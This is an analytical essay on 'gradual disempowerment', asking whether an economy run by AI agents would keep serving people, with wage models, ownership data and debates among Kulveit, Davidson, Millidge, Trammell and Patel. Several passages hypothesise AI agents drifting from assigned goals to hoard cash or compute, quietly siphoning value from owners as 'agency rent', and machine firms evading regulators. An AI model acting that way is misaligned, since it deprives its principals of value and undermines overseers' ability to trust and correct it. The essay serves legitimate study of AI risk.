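# Whether an Economy Run by AI Agents Would Keep Serving Human Needs

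## What makes an economy serve people, and how AI could change that

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools or money, without a person directing each step. If agents did most of the work, made most of the decisions and generated most of the wealth, an economy could keep growing while producing less and less of what people want. This would be part of a wider process that researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states through ordinary adoption of AI, without a sudden takeover.

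The idea is a little over a decade old. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed futures in which many AI systems compete and none dominates, including one full of economic and technical marvels with nobody left to enjoy them. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about companies that own themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that AI labour could grow beyond people's ability to oversee it, and in 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described automated companies that come to trade mostly with one another. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues took up Alexander's and Christiano's points, extended the argument to culture and the state, and gave the process its current name.

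### Buyers and workers

When enough people pay more for a thing than it costs to make, somebody makes more of it, and when they stop paying, production stops. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Anyone in a rich country who wants a cup can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas, most of them thinking about their own pay, keep a long supply chain going. None of them has to care about the customer, as long as the customer has money. People usually earn that money by working in some other supply chain, for example by driving a bus or keeping a hotel's books, and the customers there mostly have jobs too.

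So firms need people both as buyers and as workers, and wages pay for the purchases. Kulveit and colleagues report that US consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). They put the US labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, at around 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century.

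According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), consumer spending was 67.9% of US GDP in 2024 and has stayed between 66% and 69% every year since 2000.

How far labour's share of income has fallen depends on which official measure is used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. On the same measure, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gives 65% for the early 1950s. The share has therefore fallen by about twelve points, which is hard to call stable. Another official measure has barely changed in the long run. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) puts employees' pay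 at 50.9% of gross domestic income in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2021. An earlier edition of the table, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), gives the same 50.9% for 1930. But this measure leaves out what people earn by working for themselves. Many Americans worked their own farms and shops in 1930, so it probably understates how far labour's share has fallen since.

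The labour share started falling long before AI agents existed, so none of this is evidence that AI has begun to cut people out. While the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share fell from 65% to 53%, consumer spending rose from about 60% of GDP in the 1950s, 60s and 70s to about 68%. Households evidently also have money from dividends, pensions, government benefits and credit. So people's share of spending need not fall when the labour share does, at least for a decline of this size. Kulveit and colleagues expect household buying power to shrink along with the labour share unless redistribution grows on an unprecedented scale. They may be right about a labour share near zero, which no country has had, but the American data so far don't show buying power shrinking this way.

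Businesses and governments also account for some spending, and business investment can grow faster than consumer spending for a while. Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026) reports that private investment added 3.74 percentage points to the American growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, while consumer spending added 2.78. Trade subtracted 3.21 points, so imports presumably met a good part of that demand. One quarter proves very little. Businesses usually invest in the hope of later sales, and in the present economy most of those sales eventually lead to a person buying something.

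### Two meanings of serving human needs

The consumption share is a poor measure of how well people live. It reached 81.8% in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, when investment had collapsed and households were spending most of what little income they had. Few people would say the economy served Americans unusually well that year. The share was lowest in 1944, at 48.4%, when the American government had turned much of the economy over to war, but few would say Americans had lost control of their economy then.

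"Serving human needs" has two meanings. It can mean that production responds to human spending, so that when people buy more umbrellas, factories make more. Or it can mean that people actually get what they need, such as food, shelter, medicine and safety. A market does the first more or less automatically, but it does the second only for people who have money and spend it on things that are good for them.

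People without money already fare badly under this arrangement. A hungry person who can't pay for bread adds nothing to the demand for it. A drug company would find few paying customers for a treatment for a disease of the very poor, even if many people had the disease. Public programmes, charities and families fill some of these gaps, largely outside the market. Markets can also do harm by responding to human spending. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of human trafficking, which exists because some people will pay for it.

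*Gradual Disempowerment* calls a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This standard is closer to wants than to needs. The paper says that no present system meets it fully, and makes no claim about whether present systems are just. It starts from the modest premise that today's economy is "fairly aligned" and argues that AI might make it less so.

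Whether production follows human spending and whether it meets human needs are separate questions, and the difference matters a good deal for predictions about AI. If a few thousand people owned every machine and nobody else had an income, production could follow human spending perfectly and still leave billions of people in need. If machine-run firms did 95% of all the buying, the remaining 5% could still feed and house the whole population, provided it was large enough in absolute terms and reached everybody. The claim that the economy will stop responding to most people's spending and the claim that most people will go without therefore need separate arguments.

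### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which apply to economies, cultures and states alike:

1. People act on large social systems, and these systems shape people's lives in return. At present the systems give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and simply by being indispensable, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
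3. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people did, and so make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems affect each other. Money buys influence over laws, for instance, and favourable laws bring in more money.
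6. If several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

In the economy, deliberate steering includes boycotts, strikes, buying from firms whose conduct one approves of, refusing to work in certain industries, and giving to causes. The unplanned kind is less visible. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, which puts spending money in the hands of ordinary people whether or not the firm has any interest in their welfare. It has to offer conditions that some people will accept. And it has to carry out its plans through employees who may balk at a cruel order, or quit, or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned steering is the more important of the two, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it. (Ordinary shopping turns up on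 both sides of their distinction. Consumer choice is a deliberate act in their list of claims, and a few pages later consumer behaviour is the main example of implicit influence. A person who buys coffee because she wants coffee isn't trying to steer anything, though she does.)

AI labour would weaken people's power to influence firms by withholding their work or their money. A strike costs an employer very little if it can replace the strikers overnight. A harmful business that used to have trouble recruiting could staff itself with competent AI agents. A boycott has less effect when the boycotters account for less of the firm's sales.

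*Gradual Disempowerment*, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that AI could displace workers in a way that two centuries of machinery did not. Earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, like weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the work around them. A calculator does the sum, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that handles both leaves people no obvious next job.

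Four pressures would then speed adoption. Firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind firms that let AI systems decide. Companies can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas each human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, but few equivalent requirements apply to the use of AI. And once firms and students expect a skill to become automatable, they stop investing in it, which leaves fewer capable people and makes automation more attractive.

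Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. If this model is roughly right, high wages midway through the transition would be weak evidence about how it will end.

Few would dispute that people now influence the economy as buyers and workers. The argument depends more on the claim that people who are no longer needed will lose that influence. But many people are not needed as workers today and still have it. A retired teacher can spend her money like anyone else, and property law, pension law and her vote protect her. Defenders of the argument can reply that retired people live in societies that still run on other people's work, under governments that depend on working taxpayers, and that nobody knows how well their rights would survive if that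 dependence ended for everyone. Both points seem correct. Some people can keep their buying power without working, but that has never been tested for a whole population.

The argument assumes that AI becomes cheaper or better than people for nearly all work, including deciding what work to do. If people remain indispensable in a large part of production, firms still have to pay them, and the unplanned steering continues in that part.

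### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence over what the economy does but keep their living standards, and may even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they also lose the means to meet basic needs.

In a hypothetical economy, total spending is $30 trillion a year, of which households spend $20 trillion. Over some decades, AI-run firms increase the total tenfold to $300 trillion, while household spending doubles to $40 trillion. If prices don't change, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from two thirds to about 13%. Most of what the economy produces now meets demand from someone or something other than households. This is relative disempowerment, though it might feel like a boom to people who can buy more, and GDP would rise sharply.

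Suppose households have twice as much money, but the price of land rises tenfold because its supply is fixed and machine-run firms want it for power plants and data centres. The same share of a household's budget then buys a fifth as much land as before. People are better off when they buy things that machines can make in unlimited amounts, but for scarce things that firms also want, they compete against buyers whose budgets grew much faster than theirs.

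Kulveit and colleagues describe several routes to absolute disempowerment. The first, and probably the easiest to make precise, is that people are outbid for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains for human goods could also deteriorate as human customers become a minor market, with costs rising gradually long before anything disappears from the shops. They also expect markets to become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate. Some things would stay cheap throughout, especially entertainment, so a person could have endless games and still struggle to afford heating.

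Whether relative disempowerment counts as a failure depends on what it means for an economy to serve people. If it means responding to their spending, the economy has failed by definition, but if it means meeting their needs, the economy may be doing better than any in history. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if people live comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. That may not much concern a reader who cares mainly about poverty, but such a reader has a more practical reason to worry. As the land example shows, a small share of spending is harmless only as long as the things people need don't become scarce.

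### Four kinds of drift

People who worry that the economy will "drift" away from human needs can have quite different events in mind. A coffee company run by AI agents can illustrate four of them. Here, "principal" means the party that delegates a task, in this case the company's owners, and an AI is "misaligned" if it pursues something other than the goal its principal gave it.

- Money moves to owners with other goals. The company's agents do exactly what the owners ask, but the shares pass to an investor who would sooner have a data centre than a roastery, and the agents faithfully close the roastery. The new owner might be a person, a state, a fund or, if the law allowed it, an AI system.
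- Faithful agents pursue a bad proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, as profit is for benefit to customers. Told to raise repeat orders, the agents make subscriptions nearly impossible to cancel. Repeat orders go up, and the customers are worse off.
- Agents leave their assigned goals. This is goal drift: over months of operation the agents' conduct moves away from selling coffee at a profit and towards something else, perhaps piling up cash or computing capacity that no owner asked for.
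- Market selection favours some goals over others. Some coffee companies pay out their earnings to owners who spend the money on holidays and school fees. Others reinvest every cent. Nobody changes their mind about anything, yet after enough years the companies that reinvest hold most of the industry's wealth, and little of it ever reaches a household.

Only goal drift requires misaligned AI. Wealth can change hands, and firms that reinvest can outgrow the others, even if every agent does exactly what its principal tells it to. Misaligned agents could make both problems worse, for example if some of them came to control property or were unusually good at reinvesting. Whether the bad proxy counts as misalignment depends on the definition. The agents in the subscription example carried out their instructions, so they are aligned with their principal by the definition above. Many AI researchers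 use "misaligned" more broadly, for any system that fails to do what people really want from it, and would call those agents misaligned.

The four also require different evidence. Researchers can test whether AI agents depart from their assigned goals by running them for a long time and watching what they do. Such experiments would not show who will own the data centres or whether thrifty firms will take over generous ones. Those outcomes depend on property, taxes and saving, and they could be bad even if AI laboratories learned to build agents that never disobey. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

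## Who would own the wealth that AI agents produce

Most households live mainly on pay, so who gets the wealth depends first on how automation affects wages. In most economists' models, wages can rise for a long time while machines take over more of the work. The models differ on what happens once machines can do nearly all of it.

### Wages before and after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, production consists of many small tasks, and finished goods need all of them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. While many tasks still need a person, workers are scarce and machines make them more valuable, much as a second oven makes a town's only baker more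 valuable. But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks, and eventually the tasks that only people can do no longer keep everybody busy. Some people then have to take work that a machine could do equally well, and no employer will pay them more for it than the machine would cost. Because workers in the model can move between tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level, even though some tasks still need a person. Investment in new machines delays this fall, since more machines per worker keep workers scarce.

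Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66%. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow at 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, so wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up. With the numbers they chose, the collapse leaves the wage nearly two thirds below its starting level, at 0.5 compared with about 1.4.

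These were illustrations, and the figures of 20 and five years came from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Wages do worse in one of the extensions than in the main results. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the machine's level even when people always have some tasks left. If a tenth of output goes to the fixed resource, wages in the slow first future peak after about ten years and fall to that level after 25.

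In some newer models, wages fare better, but labour's share of income still falls. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and literature, which can stand still while everything else grows. Once AI can in principle do all of it, computers take over every bottleneck, and a person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace her. That value is above zero because the computing power has other uses. Restrepo finds that wages would on average be higher than before AGI, but they would stop growing while output kept growing with the stock of computers, so labour's share would shrink towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all of today's computers combined, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain,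 and 10⁵⁴ for the long-run limit of computers. On those numbers, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of today's computers, so labour's share could take a while to disappear.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models whole jobs, each of which stays with a person as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, and the rest are scattered at random across jobs, about 41% of jobs with five core tasks and 88% of jobs with twenty still need a person. If machines can do 99%, the figures fall to 5% and 18%. Near full automation, the shrinking range of human tasks cuts total labour income and the number of jobs in the same proportion. Average pay in the surviving jobs can therefore hold steady, or even rise without limit, while total pay falls towards zero, so salaries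 could be at record levels until quite late in the transition.

Edhan and Hellman also point out that firms get funding from workers, who save part of their wages and so help pay for the machines that replace them. Automating too fast can therefore cut off its own funding. Automation reaches what they call "breakaway" when saving out of income from capital and AI labour covers all the investment that further automation needs, so that it can continue without workers' savings.

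The fall in America's labour share so far fits the mild early stage of these models. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation there would raise average wages and reduce labour's share again, though pay in some industries could fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that wages rise and labour's share falls when AI and workers complement each other, but that wages fall when AI is a perfect substitute for workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if physical work stays much harder to automate than office work, it could keep labour's share above zero even with unlimited computing power. If the share did fall to zero, the income would go to whoever owns the machines.

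### Davidson's objection

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will lose their influence over the economy because they will lose their wages. Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, that this doesn't follow. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that the money would become capital income, which is income from owning assets such as shares, land, machines or data centres. People own those assets, directly or through funds, companies and governments.

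The objection covers each thing that could happen to the AI systems' own pay:

- AIs earn no wages. All income is then capital income, and it goes to human owners. The owners needn't be clever investors, because they can have very capable AI systems invest for them.
- AIs earn wages, but competition holds these down. Anyone with spare computing power can run another copy of a good AI worker, and more computing power is quick to build. Copies multiply until an AI's wage just covers the cost of running it, as Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep human wages at subsistence. An AI at subsistence can't save, so it never has money of its own with which to pull production towards what it wants.
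- AIs earn well above subsistence. Governments can then tax that income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

Davidson concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated in the hands of a few people, and takes this danger seriously. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of a different outcome, in which everyone loses power. Davidson can imagine this happening even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

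The step about subsistence has drawn the most technical criticism. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that no company can ever grow, because competition should push revenue down to costs. But some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting lead through their size or their networks of users. Davidson agrees that AI wages won't be exactly at subsistence level, but expects them to stay close to it. This seems right for an AI worker that anyone can copy, but less clearly right for an AI-run business with a trade secret or a dominant market position.

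Cheap copying of AIs also lowers human wages wherever people and AIs do the same work. So the process that keeps AIs poor doesn't help people who own no assets. In Davidson's argument, only taxes protect them.

### Which people would own it

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth. Of the listed shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54%, the next 9% hold 39%, and the bottom half hold 1%. Many poorer families own a home, but a house in a suburb of Kansas City is no use to a robot factory, and most of its price reflects an ageing building and the people who live nearby.

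Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. They suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

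The obvious precaution is to buy shares in AI companies now, but the most promising ones are often not for sale to the public. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household in this position. A sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. Listed AI shares do well in exactly that event and soften the blow, but the household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private firms, and so can't insure itself fully. (AI agents wrote the whole paper except its preface, in which Chen warns that a later result, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The point about insurance doesn't depend on it.)

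Ownership may also be concentrated in a few countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain whose firms pay foreign owners a fee, worth about an eighth of output, to use their AI. In the model, foreign owners end up with about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fee grows as AI does more of the work. A steady income, regularly reinvested, is enough to transfer ownership gradually, even if the recipient is domestic or an AI agent.

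### Companies without owners

Davidson's conclusion would fail if AI systems could own the capital themselves. At present, no major legal system treats an AI system as a person that can hold property. Companies can hold property, and AI agents can run a company's daily business, but company law usually requires at least one human director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human, while Britain requires at least one to be.

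The American limited liability company is more flexible, because its members can agree on almost any way of making decisions, including leaving them to software. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a founder could set up such a company, put a program in charge through the operating agreement, and then resign, leaving the company with no members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, since many states dissolve a company that remains without members, often after 90 days. A foundation is a more ordinary way to get a similar result. It has no owners, only a purpose and a board, and a lazy board could sign whatever its AI agents proposed, because it's much harder to legally require people to understand a document than to require them to sign it.

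People might not want to create such entities. Davidson doesn't see why competition would push them to let AIs own capital, since an owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let AI agents run the business without oversight and still keep the shares. This is a good point, because a firm's speed depends much more on who makes its decisions than on who receives its profits. People might still give property to AI systems because they pity them, admire them or think them worthy heirs. One critic of Davidson's expects some people to accept bargains like "I'm rich and powerful for the next hundred years, and then my AI takes over". If enough people did, others would have to follow to keep up in the meantime.

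### Owning in name only

Davidson's critics rely heavily on an older blog post, Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost nearly all their importance within one or two centuries, although they had seemed perfectly placed at the start. They owned most of the capital and ran the government, and the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment.

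Millidge thinks landlords lost out because the new wealth came from new kinds of capital. A factory earned far more than a field, and most of the growth went to new firms that the old rich didn't own. Buying a slice of everything, as an index fund does today, wouldn't have been enough, because such funds hold companies that are already large. Many of the new businesses needed only a small loan and then paid for their own expansion. Landlords also couldn't capture most of the gain through rent. They could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field yielded, but they had no idea how much a factory would earn on the same spot, so the industrialist kept most of the gain.

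Millidge thinks people would fail to capture all the value that AI agents create, and that the AIs would accumulate the rest. Even a 1% loss in each round of growth would eventually reduce people's share to almost nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but their share would take 69 rounds to halve. If they lost half each round, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds. Millidge believes that real incumbents keep less than half of the value. The size of the loss therefore determines whether this is a concern for the next century or for the very distant future.

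Humanity as a whole loses wealth only if that wealth passes to something other than people. The industrialists who overtook the dukes were human, so humanity lost nothing. For the comparison to work, AI agents would have to keep what they earn, as the industrialists did. Some readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disputed even the history, because the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that most noble families have vanished from view. A more important reply concerned alignment. One commenter wrote that if people had AI agents that were both competitive and strongly aligned, it would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would have kept up. Millidge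 concedes much of this in the post, seeing little direct economic reason to build AIs that act independently of people, and expects such AIs to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

Millidge's remaining argument doesn't require AIs to own anything. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know more and care more about each one. AI managers would know far more still, and work faster than any shareholder could follow. One of the authors of *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrated the possible result with Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the name of His Majesty, although His Majesty has very little say in how the government spends it. (Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I lost his head, and his son James II his throne.)

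AI agents could also withhold wealth from their owners without paying themselves. A company's agents might buy more computing power than the business needs and record it as a business expense. They would earn no wage that competition could push down or a government could tax, and the owner would see only a lower profit. Davidson acknowledged this as a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards what AIs prefer. Economists use the term "agency rent" for what delegates can keep because their principals don't know enough. Agency rent is therefore one possible source of the first 1% of wealth under AI control.

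Davidson's notes try to make the strongest opposing case. People have to use very capable but somewhat misaligned AI to keep up with their rivals, and it siphons off more than 99% of the value for its own ends, leaving them the rest. Only a minority see this happening, and everyone else denies it or denies that it's bad. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could work on the alignment problem in the meantime. The story depends on misaligned agents, and Davidson never claimed that ownership would protect people from those. The objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that without misalignment its argument leads only to some people being rich and others poor, and the replies about siphoning and bad management don't answer that objection.

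### Property needs a state

A share certificate is worth something only because courts and police will enforce it. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to Davidson that people in America and Britain tend to think of property rights as very stable, but that much more depends on the state if everyone lives on dividends or taxes. Davidson asked why more would depend on the state than today, when everything already does. Another critic answered that a worker who loses her savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A population that lives entirely on property would likewise have no other income if the state stopped protecting that property.

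States might also have less reason to protect people's wealth. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that the powerful would have a weaker incentive to care about people. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that political power may come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that advanced technology could give many people that destructive ability.

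Another member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team called this unconvincing in a comment under their essay, arguing that engineered diseases, for example, would threaten people much more than a state whose work is done by machines, and that the government would see a population able to make them as a danger to reduce. That objection seems strong, since it's hard to see why a government with robot police would respond to such threats by paying a generous pension. Large owners would probably be safer than small ones, because they could lobby, move their assets abroad and help to write the rules. If political protection weakens, the most likely early result is that fewer people own more of the wealth, as Davidson expects, though owners who depend on AI systems to protect them may not be safe forever.

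### When one pool of wealth outgrows another

Market selection, by which the owners whose wealth grows fastest come to hold most of it, does not require disloyal agents. If two pools of wealth grow at rates g1 and g2, the ratio between them changes over t years by the exponential factor exp((g1 − g2)t), so only the difference between the rates matters. Suppose a foundation whose AI agents pursue some goal of no use to people starts with 1% of all wealth, a ratio of 1 to 99 with the rest. To reach half, that ratio must grow 99-fold, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. If the foundation's wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, this takes 4.6 / 0.03, or about 153 years. If it grows 15 points faster, it takes about 31 years. Starting with 0.1% instead makes these times only about 50% longer, at roughly 230 and 46 years.

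The same saving habits can produce a gap of 3 points or 15 between the growth rates of two pools of wealth. When nobody earns wages, a pool grows at the return on its assets multiplied by the share of that return it saves. Suppose the foundation saves everything and households save a quarter. With returns of 4% a year, the foundation's wealth grows at 4% and the households' at 1%, a gap of 3 points. With returns of 20%, the rates are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15. So if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, market selection speeds up as well.

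Until now, the need for human workers has held this process back. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers. A person has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable, so part of the benefit of the owners' saving goes to wages. Trammell and Patel therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to see ever-growing fortunes as the normal course of past economies. But if robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful, wages no longer limit the process, and Piketty's account becomes right about the future.

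The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out conditions under which market selection operates. In a 1992 paper, they found that among investors who all save at the same rate, those who judge the odds correctly and maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth come to dominate. In 2006 they let investors choose how much to save. They assumed that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits and that markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade claims on every possible event. Survival then depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Of two equally well-informed investors, the more patient one ends up with almost all the wealth. If markets are incomplete, the result can fail, and investors with mistaken beliefs can even drive out those with correct ones.

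These theorems hold whatever investors want the money for, so they apply to a foundation with odd goals as much as to a family. But they assume that resources stay within limits and that markets are complete. An economy growing by 18% a year doesn't meet the first condition, and markets in which most people can't buy into the best firms don't meet the second. The theorems are therefore a reason to expect patient and well-informed owners to gain a larger share of wealth in a fully automated economy, but they don't guarantee that this would happen or show how long it would take.

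Trammell and Patel reach a related conclusion using the Kelly rule, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For example, a bet might have an equal chance of multiplying the stake by 1.6 or by 0.5. The average return is 5%, but someone who stakes everything each time has only 80% of her money left after one win and one loss. Her wealth would grow fastest in the long run if she staked a sixth of it each time. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own almost everything eventually. When saving rates and access differ, Trammell and Patel expect the world's wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, follow the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing.

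Trammell and Patel expect the future owners of wealth to be people. The *Gradual Disempowerment* author rejects this too, in a comment that puts "close to zero trust" in their essay as a forecast. Citing Millidge, the commenter expects capital to end up with AIs, since AIs will know more than human investors about the new forms of wealth. The commenter also objects that the essay treats human preferences as fixed, when culture shapes them and AI will increasingly shape culture. Someone who comes to think the future should belong to machines may willingly hand over her fortune. The point about knowledge is weaker, because Trammell and Patel assume that human owners have AI advisers as good as anyone's, so the dispute returns to whether those advisers are loyal.

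### Who saves the most

AI agents managing wealth may save more of it than households do. A fund run by AI agents has running costs, but it doesn't have to pay for food, school fees, holidays or old age, and it need never pass to heirs who might spend it. If the agents are instructed to make the fund's assets grow, any payout counts as a failure. Trammell and Patel add that it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a policy than to commit a person to one. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets every year, but that would hardly slow a fund with returns many times higher.

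An AI system with a purpose beyond growth has to spend eventually. If it wants to fill a desert with monuments and starts now, the spending slows the growth of its wealth, just as school fees slow the growth of a family's savings. People can also be as patient as any machine if they put their money in a trust and hire the same AI agents to run it. The foundation in the example therefore has to outgrow the most patient human owners, which is much harder than outgrowing the average household. Suppose that human trusts start with 5% of all wealth and the foundation with 1%, and that both earn the same return and reinvest everything. Everyone else's share dwindles, and the trusts end up with five sixths of all wealth and the foundation with one sixth.

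This would protect human ownership better than it would serve human needs. The trusts keep their share only by never paying out, so one that starts buying houses and medicine for its beneficiaries falls behind. People could own most of the world's wealth for centuries while very little of it was spent on anybody. But a tiny payout from an enormous fortune can still be a lot of money, so the beneficiaries wouldn't necessarily be poor.

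Inheritance would matter more after full automation than it does now. Today a young person without rich parents can work and save, and her savings gradually replace those of older people who spend theirs in retirement. Without wages, her wealth would depend on how much her parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. A fortune divided among four children still belongs to humans, but any of the four could spend their share. According to Trammell and Patel, heirs who squander their inheritance have always helped break up large family fortunes, and after full automation those families would have almost no way to earn the money back.

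Taxes can change this outcome, depending on whether households save or spend the proceeds. In the earlier case, assets earn 4% and households spend the equivalent of 3% of their wealth each year, while the foundation spends nothing. The government could tax all wealth at 1% a year and pay the proceeds to households. If households save the payments, their share of the world's wealth settles at one third. If they spend the payments, their share still shrinks towards zero, but the payments give them a quarter of all capital income for as long as the tax continues.

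Taxes on capital could become harder to collect, since owners can send new investment to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor who starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if returns were 5% a year, but within a year if they were 100%.

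## Whether machine firms could trade mainly with each other

Automated firms need customers no matter who owns the machines. Two well-known scenarios describe how these firms could stop depending on human customers by selling to each other.

### The Ascended Economy and the Production Web

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to feed, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys a car to drive her child to sports practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the car buyers disappear, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other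 automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building robots, with all the usual signs of growth, without benefiting any person.

Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

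Alexander also gives reasons to doubt that such a loop would form. The first companies had to sell to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company exists because of some human demand further along the chain. Nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders, even if they own the factories through many layers of funds. Accidents are still possible, because if each of a hundred layers of companies serves the next one slightly wrongly, the hundredth might do something quite useless. Alexander's present-day example is a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit price differences a fraction of a second sooner.

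The historical argument explains why companies start, but not what keeps them going. A steel company that began by supplying carmakers can switch to robot makers if they pay more, so machine firms could end up trading mainly with each other without any founder having intended it.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives a reason why companies might take that path one step at a time. In its scenario, technology firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it act faster, and the rest have to adopt it or fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with factories that can build almost anything, they form a group that needs nothing from outside, which Critch calls the Production Web. Because human-run banks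 are too slow for these companies, they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

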